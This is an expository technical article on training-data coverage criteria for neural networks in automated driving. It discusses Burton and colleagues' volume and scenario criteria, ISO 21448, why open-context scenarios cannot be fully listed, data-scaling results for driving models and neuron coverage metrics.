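# Training-data coverage criteria for neural networks in open-context systems

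## Open contexts, learned functions and the three data criteria

Training-data coverage criteria test whether a neural network's training examples are sufficient for the conditions in which it will work. They matter most for machines whose surroundings nobody can fully describe in advance, such as automated cars. Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann (2017), in *Making the Case for Safety of Machine Learning in Highly Automated Driving*, proposed three criteria for engineers to apply together: a sufficient volume of data, coverage of known critical scenarios, and a systematic effort to reduce unknown critical scenarios. The paper gives each criterion at most two sentences, which rely on concepts from both machine learning and automotive safety engineering.

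A pedestrian detector can illustrate both. A camera behind the windscreen of an automated car supplies a stream of images. A neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable parameters, takes each image and returns a box around every pedestrian in it. Other software uses the boxes to decide when to brake. Burton and colleagues worked with a similar detector, a convolutional neural network (a type well suited to images) that finds objects in camera pictures as part of a collision-avoidance system.

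### Learning from examples

The detector is the product of supervised training, which means learning from inputs paired with correct answers. Engineers collect images, and annotators draw the correct boxes by hand. Training software passes an image through the network, compares the network's boxes with the annotators' boxes, and computes a number, the loss, that grows with the disagreement. It then shifts the network's parameters, or weights, slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and goes on to further images. In symbols, training looks for weights w that make the average

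L(w) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f_w(xᵢ), yᵢ)

small, where xᵢ is the i-th of n images, yᵢ its annotation, f_w the network with weights w, and ℓ the loss on one image.

The sum includes only the images in the collection, so a condition that appears in none of them has no direct influence on the weights, and a rare condition has little. If 10 images in 100,000 show a person in a wheelchair, a network that fails on all ten can still have a very low average loss.

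Engineers normally divide their annotated images into three sets. They use the training set to fit the network's weights and the validation set to compare versions of the network, choose settings and decide when to stop training. Safety engineers also use "validation" more broadly, to mean showing that the whole vehicle is safe enough. The test set is held back until the end to estimate how well the finished network performs on images that influenced none of these decisions. Separating the sets guards against overfitting, in which a network fits the peculiarities of its training images and does badly on new ones. It does not guard against gaps that all three sets share. For example, if every image comes from the same summer drives, a high test score provides no evidence of how well the network performs in snow.

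Coverage of the training set is therefore separate from coverage of the test set. The network can learn about wheelchair users from pictures of them in the training set, and engineers can use pictures of them in the test set to check whether it has. Much of the research on coverage measures test data or recorded driving, and its results do not apply to training data without further argument.

The training set has a second role with no counterpart in ordinary software. Engineers can specify a cruise control by writing down the distance the car must keep at each speed, but nobody can write down the rule for finding pedestrians in millions of pixel values. This rule, the correct mapping from images to boxes, is the target function, and the network only approximates it. Engineers can still state how good the approximation must be. Burton and colleagues offer a template: locate persons from a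 distance X1, with a lateral accuracy X2, a false negative rate X3 (people missed) and a false positive rate X4 (people reported where there are none). The four values may vary with the car's speed or the time left before a collision.

Such a requirement does not specify what a pedestrian looks like. Only the training examples do, which is why Burton and colleagues regard the functional specification as encoded in the training data. In conventional software, a safety reviewer can read the requirements, notice that none of them mentions wheelchair users, and ask for one that does. In the detector, the same omission is a lack of training images showing wheelchair users. The reviewer cannot find it by inspecting the code, because the learned behaviour is stored in large matrices of numbers, for which coding guidelines and measures of code coverage (how much of a program the tests have run) provide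 no relevant insight.

### Open contexts and functional insufficiencies

An open context is an operating environment whose conditions nobody can define clearly and completely at design time. A city street is an open context, while a fenced warehouse with marked lanes is much closer to a closed one. The vocabulary for such environments comes largely from the international standard ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022).

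Manufacturers begin by limiting the environment. ISO (2022) uses the term operational design domain, or ODD, for the specific conditions under which a driving automation system is designed to function. For the pedestrian detector these might be urban roads, speeds up to 50 km/h, daylight or street lighting, and no snow. Even within these limits, the people, objects and lighting are too varied to list.

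Within the domain, the unit of analysis is the scenario, which is a situation and its course over time. ISO defines it in terms of scenes, which are snapshots of the surroundings and everyone in them. In one scenario, a child steps out from behind a parked van at dusk, in rain, while the car approaches at 40 km/h. A single training image captures one moment of this. Five hundred frames of the same child are still only one scenario, so the number of images can be a poor guide to the number of scenarios. This scenario is also critical, meaning that poor performance by the detector in it could lead to harm. A scenario in which the detector misses someone on a far pavement behind a fence would usually not be critical.

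The harm need not come from a broken part or a programming fault. It can also come from a functional insufficiency, which is a shortfall in what the system can do. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) distinguishes insufficiencies caused by incomplete requirements from those caused by technical limitations. Either kind may stay harmless until a particular circumstance, called the triggering condition, activates it. ISO gives the example of an emergency brake that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and stops the car on a highway. Every component works as built. The insufficiency is the inaccurate perception, and the triggering condition is whatever in the scene led to the confusion.

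The two sources are hard to separate in a learned function. If the training set contains no wheelchair users, the detector has an incomplete specification, because the data are the specification. The detector also has a technical limitation, because it will probably miss some wheelchair users.

An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults, and ISO designed the two standards to complement each other. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) use ISO 26262's definition of residual risk as the risk that remains once the safety measures are in place. Risk here combines the probability of harm with its severity. No car eliminates residual risk, so someone has to decide how much is acceptable.

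Betschinske and colleagues show how this can work with an example from an annex of ISO 21448, again an emergency brake that sometimes brakes for no reason. Traffic statistics supply the distance M that all vehicles travel in a year and the number A of rear-end collisions. The average distance between such collisions is then

B = M / A.

Unwanted braking must occur at most once per distance B. With invented figures of 600 billion kilometres and 300,000 collisions, B is 2 million kilometres. The comparison is cautious in one respect, since an unwanted stop does not always end in a collision, and engineers can add a safety factor to make it stricter. A detector that reports pedestrians who are not there could cause such braking. However, the criterion applies to the vehicle's behaviour and includes no rule for converting B into a number or mixture of training images.

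A safety case, or assurance case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. Burton argues in *Zen and the art of safety assurance for machine learning* that a perfect safety case is never possible during design, and that manufacturers must therefore keep monitoring performance in the field.

### The four areas of ISO 21448

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the engineers know of them and whether they cause hazardous behaviour. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025) list the four resulting areas by number in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*. The table gives illustrative examples for the pedestrian detector.

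| Area | Kind of scenario | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, not hazardous | An adult uses a lit crossing, and the detector finds her reliably |
| 2 | Known, hazardous | Engineers have found that the detector misses people in front of a low sun |
| 3 | Unknown, hazardous | The detector misses people carrying large sheets of cardboard, and nobody has noticed |
| 4 | Unknown, not hazardous | Nobody has considered people on stilts, but the detector finds them |

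The area a scenario falls into depends on the system as well as on conditions on the street. Better training can move the low-sun scenario from area 2 to area 1, and a careless software update can move it back.

Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, set out what the standard requires for the two hazardous areas. For area 2, engineers evaluate the risk explicitly and reduce it by modifying the function. They cannot evaluate area 3 scenario by scenario, so they must use statistical testing to show that the remaining risk is low enough. The paper also repeats the standard's caution that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, while the risk also depends on how often each scenario occurs and how severe the harm would be. Many rare events may therefore pose less risk in total than one dangerous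 situation that arises every week.

The size of the hazardous set is difficult to determine in any case. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), ISO 21448 contains no method or metric for doing so, although it suggests 16 methods for evaluating residual risk. The standard does require sufficient coverage of the relevant scenario space, but it applies that requirement to verification and validation, meaning tests and test drives. A separate, later ISO specification for road vehicles that use AI, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers training data more directly. ISO's draft abstract for it lists data quality and completeness among its subjects.

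### The proposal of 2017

When Burton and colleagues wrote, ISO 21448 was still in preparation and focused mainly on driver assistance, and ISO 26262 offered little guidance on functions that learn. They concluded that engineers would have to argue safety from first principles, and that compliance with a standard would be only one part of the argument.

The top claim of their safety case is that the residual risk associated with functional insufficiencies in the object detection function is acceptable. This claim holds only under a given definition of the required performance and several assumptions. One concerns the types of objects in the environment and how often they occur. Another concerns the input, for instance that the camera's resolution is high enough to detect people at 100 metres. A third is that a network of the chosen type could meet the requirements, given the right data and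 settings.

Burton and colleagues then make one sub-claim for each of five causes of insufficiency. The one relevant to data coverage is that the environment is well defined and reflected in the training data. They support it by observing that dangerous situations are often rare, or too risky to stage, and so tend to be missing from the collected data. Even a perfect training set would leave much of the other four sub-claims unproven, because they concern changes in the environment over time, uniform behaviour across critical situations, differences between the computers used in training and in the car, and changes to the rest of the vehicle.

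Burton and colleagues list the three criteria under training-data coverage, one of five types of evidence. The other four are explanations of what the network has learned, estimates of its uncertainty, black-box tests and checks while driving.

**Training data volume.** There should be enough data to provide a statistically relevant spread of scenarios and to stabilise what they call a strong coverage of the network's weightings. They do not explain the second phrase, but it most likely means that the examples should exercise the weights broadly, until more data no longer changes them much.

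**Coverage of known, critical scenarios.** Engineers use the physics of the system and its environment, along with earlier validation exercises, to identify classes of scenarios in which the function should behave similarly. The easy classes are day and night, weather, and traffic situations. Rare classes need targeted data collection and possibly synthetic images. For the pedestrian detector, a team might hire actors to step out from behind parked vans on a closed track, or render the scene on a computer.

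**Minimisation of unknown, critical scenarios.** Designers will miss some critical combinations of classes. For this criterion, Burton and colleagues call for systematic identification of equivalence classes in the training data, combined with statistical coverage during both training and validation. An equivalence class is a set of inputs that engineers treat as interchangeable because the function should behave alike on all of them. Once rain, dusk and partly hidden children are defined as classes, a team can check whether the data contain all three together, even if nobody had thought of that combination before. This method cannot reveal a condition for which nobody has defined a class, but data gathered broadly from real traffic may still contain it, which is presumably why the criterion also calls for statistical coverage.

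The last two criteria resemble areas 2 and 3 of the later standard, but "critical" in the criteria differs from "hazardous" in the standard. A child stepping out from behind a van is critical for any detector, because a miss could kill her. If a detector reliably finds her, ISO would place the same scenario in area 1. The criteria therefore require training data on dangerous situations whether or not the current network fails in them.

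Burton and colleagues expected a combination of complementary criteria, applied in parallel, to be most effective, and wrote that it "may include" these three. Data can meet any one of them and still be inadequate. Ten million frames recorded on June afternoons would meet a volume criterion but include no night scenes. A dataset built around known dangers can include night, rain and children but no child on a rainy night. A dataset that covers every combination of conditions may have only one image of each, too few for the network to learn from.

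Burton and colleagues did not specify how many images are enough, how finely to divide the classes, how many examples each class needs, or what level of remaining risk counts as adequately minimised. They also did not test the criteria on a trained network. They described their example as less than a comprehensive safety case. The work they left for later includes developing new verification techniques, showing that these techniques work, and getting the industry to agree on which arguments about risk it accepts.

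## Why the operating scenarios cannot all be listed in advance

If engineers could list every situation the pedestrian detector will meet in its operational design domain, they could collect training images of each, and the third criterion would be unnecessary because no unknown critical scenarios would be left to minimise. Such a list is impossible in an open context by definition, but the definition does not show that city streets are an open context. The argument that they are has five premises and concludes that nobody can show that a list made at design time is complete.

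### The argument

A camera that records one million pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, can produce 256^3,000,000 different images, a number with more than seven million digits. Nearly all of these images are noise, but they still include far too many recognisable street scenes to list. Most differences between the scenes do not matter, since a pedestrian in a grey coat is still a pedestrian if the coat is slightly darker. Engineers therefore describe scenes by conditions such as weather, lighting and clothing rather than by pixel values.

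Developers can list every operating scenario in advance only if they know which conditions matter, and at design time they do not know them all. Poddey, Brade and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* that which conditions matter depends on the system as well as its surroundings. Metal structures may matter to a radar, while heat radiation may be irrelevant to a car without a thermal sensor. Neural networks make the listing harder because training determines which visual cues they rely on, so a list written before training cannot account for those cues.

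In *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, Koopman and Fratrik (2019) tried to list the factors they had found relevant in autonomous vehicle projects. The US road safety agency had already named road types, geography, speed, weather and "other domain constraints". In Koopman and Fratrik's experience, these other constraints were numerous and hard to list without long practice. Their list includes funeral processions, street dining, blue stop signs, bouncing drink cans and insects smashed against a sensor. They call it "almost certainly incomplete".

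Conditions also combine, and every new condition multiplies the number of combinations. Koopman and Fratrik warn that a combination can be dangerous even when engineers have handled each of its factors separately. A detector might find people in rain and people under street lamps, yet miss them where wet asphalt reflects the lamps.

The environment also changes. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of electric scooters, which nobody foresaw. Many detection datasets contain none, and a detector trained on such data would generally label the riders as pedestrians. The system itself can also cause changes. Burton and colleagues expect human drivers to behave differently around automated vehicles, and pedestrians may too, for example by stepping out sooner once they learn that these cars always stop.

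Finally, as Burton and colleagues noted, some critical events are too rare or too dangerous to record. Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) report in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* that driving straight and making regular turns account for about 90% of the manoeuvres in nuScenes, an established dataset of recorded driving. In the University of York's *Are we nearly there yet?* (2020), Burton uses German crash statistics to estimate that collisions happen on average once every 3.85 million kilometres, so a recording campaign of 100,000 kilometres would probably contain none. A large fleet will still meet such rare events. If 100,000 cars each drive 15,000 kilometres a year, an event that happens once in 10 million kilometres will happen to the fleet about 150 times a year.

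Engineers cannot derive a provably complete list of operating scenarios because nobody has a full description of the domain. Watching traffic until nothing new turns up cannot prove a list complete either, because a rare event may take longer to appear than the observation lasts, and the street may change in the meantime. Statistical methods can estimate how much remains unseen, but they cannot prove that the list is complete.

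### Infinite, too long, or impossible to verify

Discussions of open contexts often conflate three claims: that no finite list of operating scenarios exists, that one exists but is too long to use, and that a usable one exists but nobody can verify it. Which claim is true depends on how much detail the list uses to describe the world.

No finite list can include every scenario if the descriptions include continuous quantities. *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) describes scenarios at three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a sentence, such as "a child steps out from behind a van". A logical scenario adds parameters with ranges, such as a car speed of 20 to 50 km/h and a distance to the child of 5 to 40 metres. A concrete scenario fixes every value, such as 38.2 km/h and 14.6 metres. One logical scenario can therefore yield infinitely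 many concrete ones. Engineers can make the list finite by testing only points on a grid of parameter values, but the paper cites earlier work in which a grid missed scenarios more critical than those it included. That result concerns simulated tests, but training images rendered only at grid points could have the same problem.

A digital camera can produce only a finite number of different images, but there are too many to list. Burton and colleagues write of the "infinite dimensionality" of input images, which is not strictly true of a digital camera, but the practical consequence is much the same. When a list is too long, engineers can sample from it or group similar cases.

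A list of scenarios is useful for judging training data only if it separates every condition that changes the detector's performance. The two-item list "a person is in view" and "no person is in view" is complete by logic alone, but it doesn't meet this requirement, because the detector may find some people and miss others. Nobody can prove that a list meets the requirement, whatever its length.

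Poddey and colleagues argue that any finite description of an open context is a model that rests on assumptions, many of them unstated, and that those assumptions cannot be formally proven for a complex system in such a context. They also claim that an open context has infinitely many characteristics, but their main argument would hold even if the street had only finitely many states. They conclude that engineers should make the assumptions explicit and keep checking them after release.

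### The kangaroo

Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) observe in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* that one can always come up with another type of scenario, and that a single new object may be enough to challenge a system. Their example, from Volvo's road tests in Australia, is a kangaroo.

Volvo's animal detection system had trouble with kangaroos but not with deer or caribou, according to SiliconANGLE's *Volvo’s self-driving car technology meets formidable foe in Australia’s kangaroo* (2017). David Pickett, the technical manager of Volvo Australia, said that a kangaroo in mid-air looks further away than it is, then looks closer when it lands. Just Auto's *Saving Skippy* attributed the problem to the system's use of the road surface as a reference point.

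Simple geometry shows how this can happen. Suppose a camera sits at height h, and the software assumes that an animal's feet are on the road. If the feet are really at height z and distance d, the line of sight through them reaches the road further on, and the software computes an apparent distance of

d′ = d · h / (h − z).

If the camera is 1.5 metres above the ground, a kangaroo 20 metres away appears to be 30 metres away when its feet are half a metre off the ground. When it lands, the estimate falls back to 20 metres. Volvo's actual calculation may have been more elaborate.

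*Self-driving Volvos Out-Smarted by Kangaroos* (Auto Connected Car News, 2017) reports that Volvo had been testing in Australia since October 2015 and had sent a team to film and study kangaroos at the roadside. By then, any list of scenarios could have included kangaroos. But the engineers had not anticipated the effect of hopping, which mattered only because of how the system estimated distance. A sensor that measures distance directly would not have depended on the assumption behind that estimate.

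Volvo's earlier tests could not have exposed its self-driving cars' problem with kangaroos. The Drive's *Volvo's Self-Driving Cars Can't Understand Kangaroos* notes that Volvo had tested with moose in Sweden, and that moose stay roughly level with the ground. When a system and its tests rest on the same assumption, passing the tests appears to confirm the assumption. Poddey and colleagues call this kind of result a misleading argument.

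The kangaroo case is a single anecdote from road testing and includes no measurements of training data. If the fault lay in the distance rule, more pictures of kangaroos might not have fixed it. But the case shows that a list of scenarios can include the right object and still omit the property that causes the failure.

### A fenced depot

When the pedestrian detector is on a driverless tractor in a fenced depot, the operator decides who comes in, what they wear, how bright the lights are and how fast anything moves. If the list of scenarios includes only people in high-visibility jackets, the operator can turn away everyone else. The operator can largely make the depot match the list, which engineers can't do on a public street, where they have to discover what is there.

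This weakens the premises about unknown conditions and change but barely reduces the variety of images, because the depot's camera can also produce more pictures than anyone could list. Pixel-level variety alone therefore does not make a context open.

*From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) gives a different kind of finite list, made up of 21 driving behaviours for highways, cities and hubs. Designers can complete this list because they choose what the vehicle does, but they do not choose its surroundings, and the paper has to combine the behaviours with the parameters of the operational design domain to obtain scenarios. Even in the depot, a tarpaulin may blow over the fence or a visitor may get in without a jacket. The depot differs from an open setting only in degree, but the difference matters for the safety case because someone at the depot is responsible for keeping each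 assumption true.

### Four objections

Manufacturers can narrow the operational design domain, which Koopman and Fratrik agree shortens the list of scenarios. A car confined to Sweden, for example, would not need to cope with kangaroos. But such limits exclude only what engineers have thought to exclude. A domain defined as "urban roads, up to 50 km/h, no snow" does not rule out a new kind of scooter. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (2021) similarly notes that many unusual cases are by definition absent from the description of the domain. The car must also notice when it has left the domain, for instance when snow begins to fall, so it has to recognise conditions outside those it was built for. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, add that the description reflects human understanding and then shapes data collection, testing and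 deployment. An omission can therefore pass from the description into both the training and test sets.

Listing abstract types, such as "lane change" or "cut-in", is more promising than listing concrete situations. *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving* (2022) describes an analysis that aims to produce a finite catalogue of abstract scenarios and an argument for its coverage. This solves the problem of length, but it is still difficult to verify that the catalogue is complete, and researchers handle this differently. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) explicitly assumes that every scenario in the domain fits at least one category, though covering them all may take many categories. *Tagging Real-World Scenarios for the Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) accepts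 that the categories will not cover everything that can occur.

A catch-all category makes any catalogue formally complete. *nuReasoning* (2026), a dataset of unusual driving situations, sorts recorded clips into 14 types, the last for other safety-relevant cases. A clip of a kangaroo would fit under "animals" and one of something nobody has imagined under "other", but engineers cannot tell from either label what training images to collect. Sorting clips into predefined types can even conceal gaps in coverage. Hauer and colleagues discuss American driving data that researchers had assigned to six types defined by hand, and note that this procedure prevents the discovery of new types.

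A network can partly make up for scenarios missing from its training data by generalising, meaning that it performs well on inputs unlike its training examples. Without some generalisation, it would fail on every new street. Abrecht and colleagues accept that a network may be right about something it has never seen, but a steady supply of unfamiliar inputs makes errors more likely. Wagner and colleagues found mixed results when they tested seven driving models on recorded scenarios such as road closures, accidents and construction zones. Four of the models generate a chain of reasoning before they act. The best of these had a mean planning score of 5.06, against 3.52 for the best of the other three, although one reasoning model scored only 3.13. Most means were between 3 and 5, which the researchers associate with ignoring an instruction or driving at the wrong speed, and they call generalisation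 "still limited". They tested planning and not pedestrian detection, which they think has progressed further. The test also used kinds of event that people already knew to look for.

A good test result may overstate how well a network generalises. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, observe that simulator benchmarks typically reuse training scenarios, so success may reflect memorisation. They built 17 new classes of scenario and paired each altered route with a familiar one. According to *BLUE* (2026), a paper on driving models, the road layout and traffic stay the same within each pair, and the novelties include crossing animals and a fully blocked road. Such a benchmark can measure how much performance falls on these novelties, but it can include only scenarios its designers thought of.

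Human drivers are not trained on everything either. Koopman and Fratrik say that people can reasonably be expected to handle most of what is on their list, although driving instructors do not teach each item, such as funeral processions or drink cans. *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) concludes that automated cars need common sense more than additional data. Human driving does show that safe driving does not require a complete list, but it does not show that a list can be complete or that engineers can assume a network has a person's general knowledge. A driver who sees an electric scooter for the first time understands that a person is standing on something with wheels. Engineers need evidence to determine whether a detector represents the rider in a way that leads to safe braking. Generating the right reasoning is not enough, since Wagner and colleagues found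 that the actions models described differed from the actions they executed in 50 to 97% of scenarios, depending on the model.

### The gap between the data and the domain

Abrecht and colleagues apply the argument about lists to data. They distinguish the distribution of objects, conditions and events in the operational design domain (ODD) from the sample engineers have during development, which includes the training, validation and test sets. They conclude that "there will always be a gap between the sampled data and the ODD".

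The sample can have the wrong proportions, as when 2% of the images show night but the car does 30% of its driving at night. It can also miss part of the domain, as with the scooters. The paper applies both points to synthetic images as well as recorded ones. It raises particular concern about heavy tails, where the probability of increasingly unusual events falls so slowly that engineers cannot neglect them.

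This argument is conceptual and gives no estimate of how large the gap is for any particular dataset. Not every gap causes harm, either. If a certain stop sign is missing from the training data but the network mistakes it for another sign that requires stopping, the car still stops.

Abrecht and colleagues recommend recording data in many real situations and conditions, not only on test tracks or in simulation, so that details nobody specified enter the data by chance. They also want monitoring in the field to uncover unknown conditions, which engineers can then add to the specification. Similarly, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) bases the claim that the list of scenarios is complete on continuing review by suitable people, during design and at fixed points after deployment.

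## Data volume

Burton and colleagues' volume criterion requires enough training data to provide a statistically relevant spread of scenarios and to stabilise the coverage of the network's weights. A team can check the spread before training, but the coverage of the weights depends on the network, so it can change when the team trains a different network on the same data. The criterion does not specify a unit of volume, and the usual units (frames, hours and kilometres) can all be misleading.

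### Frames and encounters

Suppose the team behind the pedestrian detector has a million frames, recorded at 10 a second, or about 28 hours of driving. If a condition such as a wheelchair user crossing the road appears in one frame in 100,000, the team can expect 10 frames of it. If the frames were independent, the chance of having none would be e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000.

Frames from a video are not independent. A wheelchair user who stays in view for five seconds appears in 50 consecutive frames, all of which show the same person, street and light. If the condition always comes in runs of 50, the expected 10 frames are only 10/50 = 0.2 encounters. Assuming that encounters occur independently and at a constant rate, the chance of having none is

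e^(−0.2) ≈ 0.82.

About four in five such datasets would contain no wheelchair user, and the rest would usually contain 50 similar pictures of one. The average is still 10 frames per dataset, so a calculation based on frames doesn't show the problem. For a 95% chance of at least one encounter, the team needs enough data to expect 3 encounters, which is 15 million frames, or about 417 hours. To expect 100 encounters, it would need almost 14,000 hours.

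Statisticians describe this effect with an effective sample size. If frames come in runs of length m, and ρ is the correlation between frames in the same run, then for estimating an average, n frames are worth about

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. When ρ is 1, every run counts as a single frame. When ρ is 0.9 and runs are 50 frames long, 1,000 frames are worth about 22. The correlation depends on what the team wants to know, since fifty frames of a man walking show many leg positions but only one coat.

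Even in very large datasets, the number of training examples can overstate the amount of independent data. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes the training data for a Waymo model that predicts how road users will move. The data include 447,000 hours of driving in 59.8 million 30-second segments. The researchers cut each segment into overlapping 16-second windows that start 1.5 seconds apart, which produced 541 million training examples. Neighbouring examples therefore share 14.5 of their 16 seconds, so the number of independent examples must be far below 541 million.

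### Learning curves

A learning curve shows how error on held-out data changes with the size of the training set. For many networks it roughly follows the formula

error(n) = a · n^(−b) + c,

where n is the amount of training data, a sets the scale of the error, b determines how quickly the error falls, and c is a floor that more data of the same kind will not lower. The floor can come from wrong annotations, from images that lack the necessary information, or from a network that is too small for the task. If b is 0.4, halving the part of the error above the floor takes about 5.7 times as much data, and cutting it to a tenth takes about 316 times as much. Engineers can fit the curve to small datasets and extrapolate it to decide whether further collection is worth the cost.

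The error in this formula is an average in which each class of situation counts in proportion to its frequency:

average error = Σ p_k · e_k,

where p_k is the share of class k in the held-out data and e_k is the error on that class. For wheelchair users at a share of 0.01%, going from missing all of them to finding all of them improves the average by only 0.01 percentage points, which random variation between training runs could easily hide.

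A rare class also has its own learning curve, which depends mainly on its p_k · n examples. If this curve has the same a and b as the curve for a class that appears in every image, and the floor is ignored, the error on the rare class is p_k^(−b) times as large, which is about 40 times for a share of 0.01% and a b of 0.4. The real ratio could be lower, because a network can learn something about wheelchair users from other pedestrians, or higher, because the examples come in runs. The average curve can be almost flat while the error on the rare class is still high and would fall quickly with more examples.

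*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) gives an example from outside driving. It evaluates 32 models that match images with text, trained on 80 million to 2 billion image-text pairs. The models were weak at negation and at relations in space and time, which the training data seldom express. The paper extrapolates the scaling curves and concludes that reaching human performance on these skills by scale alone would take an intractable amount of computation.

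### Scaling results for driving models

Several groups have recently fitted such curves to driving models. Naumann, Gu and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) trained networks that turn camera images directly into a planned path (*Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*). Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained driving policies on Waymo's publicly released recordings (*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*). Besnier, Cao and colleagues at Valeo.ai (2026) trained models that generate driving video (*How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?*). None of these systems is a pedestrian detector, but all the data sizes in the table refer to training data.

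| Study | Training data | Fitted relationship | Where gains flatten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naumann and colleagues | 16 to 8,192 hours | Error above the floor falls with hours of data, exponent about 0.4 | In simulated driving, after 256 hours |
| Baniodeh and colleagues | 447,000 hours | Best model size grows as compute^0.63, best number of examples as compute^0.44 | Loss bends towards a floor |
| Jeon and colleagues | Up to about 90,000 scenes of 9 seconds | Errors follow a curved power law | After about 20,000 scenes, for a policy that copies human driving |
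| Besnier and colleagues | 5,500 hours | Exponents of 0.21 for model size and about 0.74 for clips processed | Little difference between 55 and 5,500 hours of unique footage |

Of these exponents, only NVIDIA's directly relates error to the amount of driving collected. Besnier and colleagues count every clip the model processes, including repeats, so their 0.74 describes longer training rather than a larger collection. Waymo's exponents describe how best to divide computation between model size and training examples. With ten times the computation, the best model has about 4.3 times as many parameters and trains on about 2.8 times as many examples.

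Naumann and colleagues measured the distance between the car's predicted and actual positions after three seconds. Extrapolating from 8,192 hours of data, they estimated that a 1% improvement would need about 4,000 more hours, a 3% improvement 29,000 and a 5% improvement 273,000. The required hours rise so steeply because the fitted curve levels off at about 93% of the error at 8,192 hours, which implies that even unlimited data of the same kind would reduce the error by only about 7%.

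That floor depends on the network as well as the data. When the researchers replaced the part of the network that processes images with a larger one, the new network reached the same error with about 3,000 hours. The extrapolations tended to underestimate how much data was needed. A curve fitted to datasets of up to 2,048 hours predicted that reaching a given error would take 4,793 hours, but it took 8,192.

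The NVIDIA team also fitted a separate curve for each type of manoeuvre. Lane keeping made up 91.8% of the data, so the overall curve mostly describes it. It improved with an exponent of 0.41, while lane changes, at 3% of the data, improved more slowly, with an exponent of 0.35. Turns, at 5.2%, needed a different formula and began to level off at the largest data sizes. Even lane changes, the rarest of the three, are 3,000 times as common as the wheelchair example above, so these results provide little information about conditions that rare.

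Average loss can reveal little about missing data. Besnier and colleagues held the amount of training fixed and reduced the pool of unique footage from 5,500 hours to 55, so the model processed the same clips many more times. The average loss rose only from 0.0939 to 0.0980. If the footage had contained wheelchair users at the rate assumed above, this reduction would have cut the expected number of encounters from about 40 to 0.4. A team that judged volume by average loss alone might have concluded that 55 hours were nearly enough. However, the model generated video, which is a different task from detecting people, and the researchers expect new footage to matter more for larger models that train for longer.

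Jeon and colleagues looked for the same problem inside their driving policies. They trained simple classifiers to extract a policy's predictions of where other vehicles would go from its internal activations. More training data improved these predictions mainly for vehicles driving straight and for a mixed category of easy cases, and much less for vehicles turning or reversing. In near-collisions, the policies often predicted the critical vehicle's movement too late. The plateau at 20,000 scenes also depended on the training method. A policy that learned by trial and error in simulation had far fewer collisions, although it trained on at most 10,000 scenes.

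Most of these error measures are open-loop, meaning they compare the model's output with a recording, and the model's decisions don't affect what happens next. In closed-loop tests the model drives in a simulator, where one small error can lead to another. Naumann and colleagues found that open-loop error kept falling while the distance between failures in simulation levelled off at about one kilometre. They tested only lane keeping on two highway routes with little traffic.

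At Waymo, by contrast, Baniodeh and colleagues found that failures in simulation kept falling as they increased model size, data and computation together. They counted a run as a failure if the car collided or if it progressed much faster or slower than the human driver had, so the failure count could fall without an equal fall in collisions.

*A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a case where the two kinds of measure moved in opposite directions. Additional open-loop training of one driving model raised its pedestrian collision rate in closed-loop tests from 0.356 to 0.749, while additional closed-loop training reduced it to 0.123. A learning curve is therefore much stronger evidence for a safety case if it tracks the relevant failures separately for each class.

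A flat curve does not prove that the team has enough data. Baniodeh and colleagues list several possible causes of their floor. Human behaviour may be hard to predict beyond a certain point, but the cause could also be the limited dataset, repeated passes through it, overlap between examples, or information lost before it reaches the model. Each would call for a different remedy.

### Coverage of the network's weights

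No standard measure exists for how well data cover a network's weights. The closest established measure is neuron coverage, which concerns activations instead. An activation is the output of one unit, or neuron, for a particular input. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage as a counterpart to the coverage measures that programmers use for code. A neuron counts as covered if its activation exceeds a threshold t for at least one input, and

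neuron coverage = number of covered neurons / number of all neurons.

With a threshold of 0.75, the 10,000 images in a standard test set of handwritten digits covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks.

Researchers have since proposed many variants, and *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) compares several of them. K-multisection coverage divides the range of each neuron's activations on the training data into k sections and counts how many sections the test inputs reach. Boundary coverage counts how often test inputs push neurons beyond either end of that range. A training set would score zero on boundary coverage because its own activations define the range.

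The choice of metric and settings can change the result completely. These are the scores that one test set of digits achieved on a small network, LeNet-1:

| Metric | Setting | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Threshold 0 | 100% |
| Neuron coverage | Threshold 0.75 | 23.8% |
| K-multisection coverage | 10 sections | 95.0% |
| K-multisection coverage | 1,000 sections | 60.2% |
| Boundary coverage | Limits from training data | 0.87% |

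A safety case that cites "95% coverage" therefore means little unless it also explains why that metric and setting are relevant to safety.

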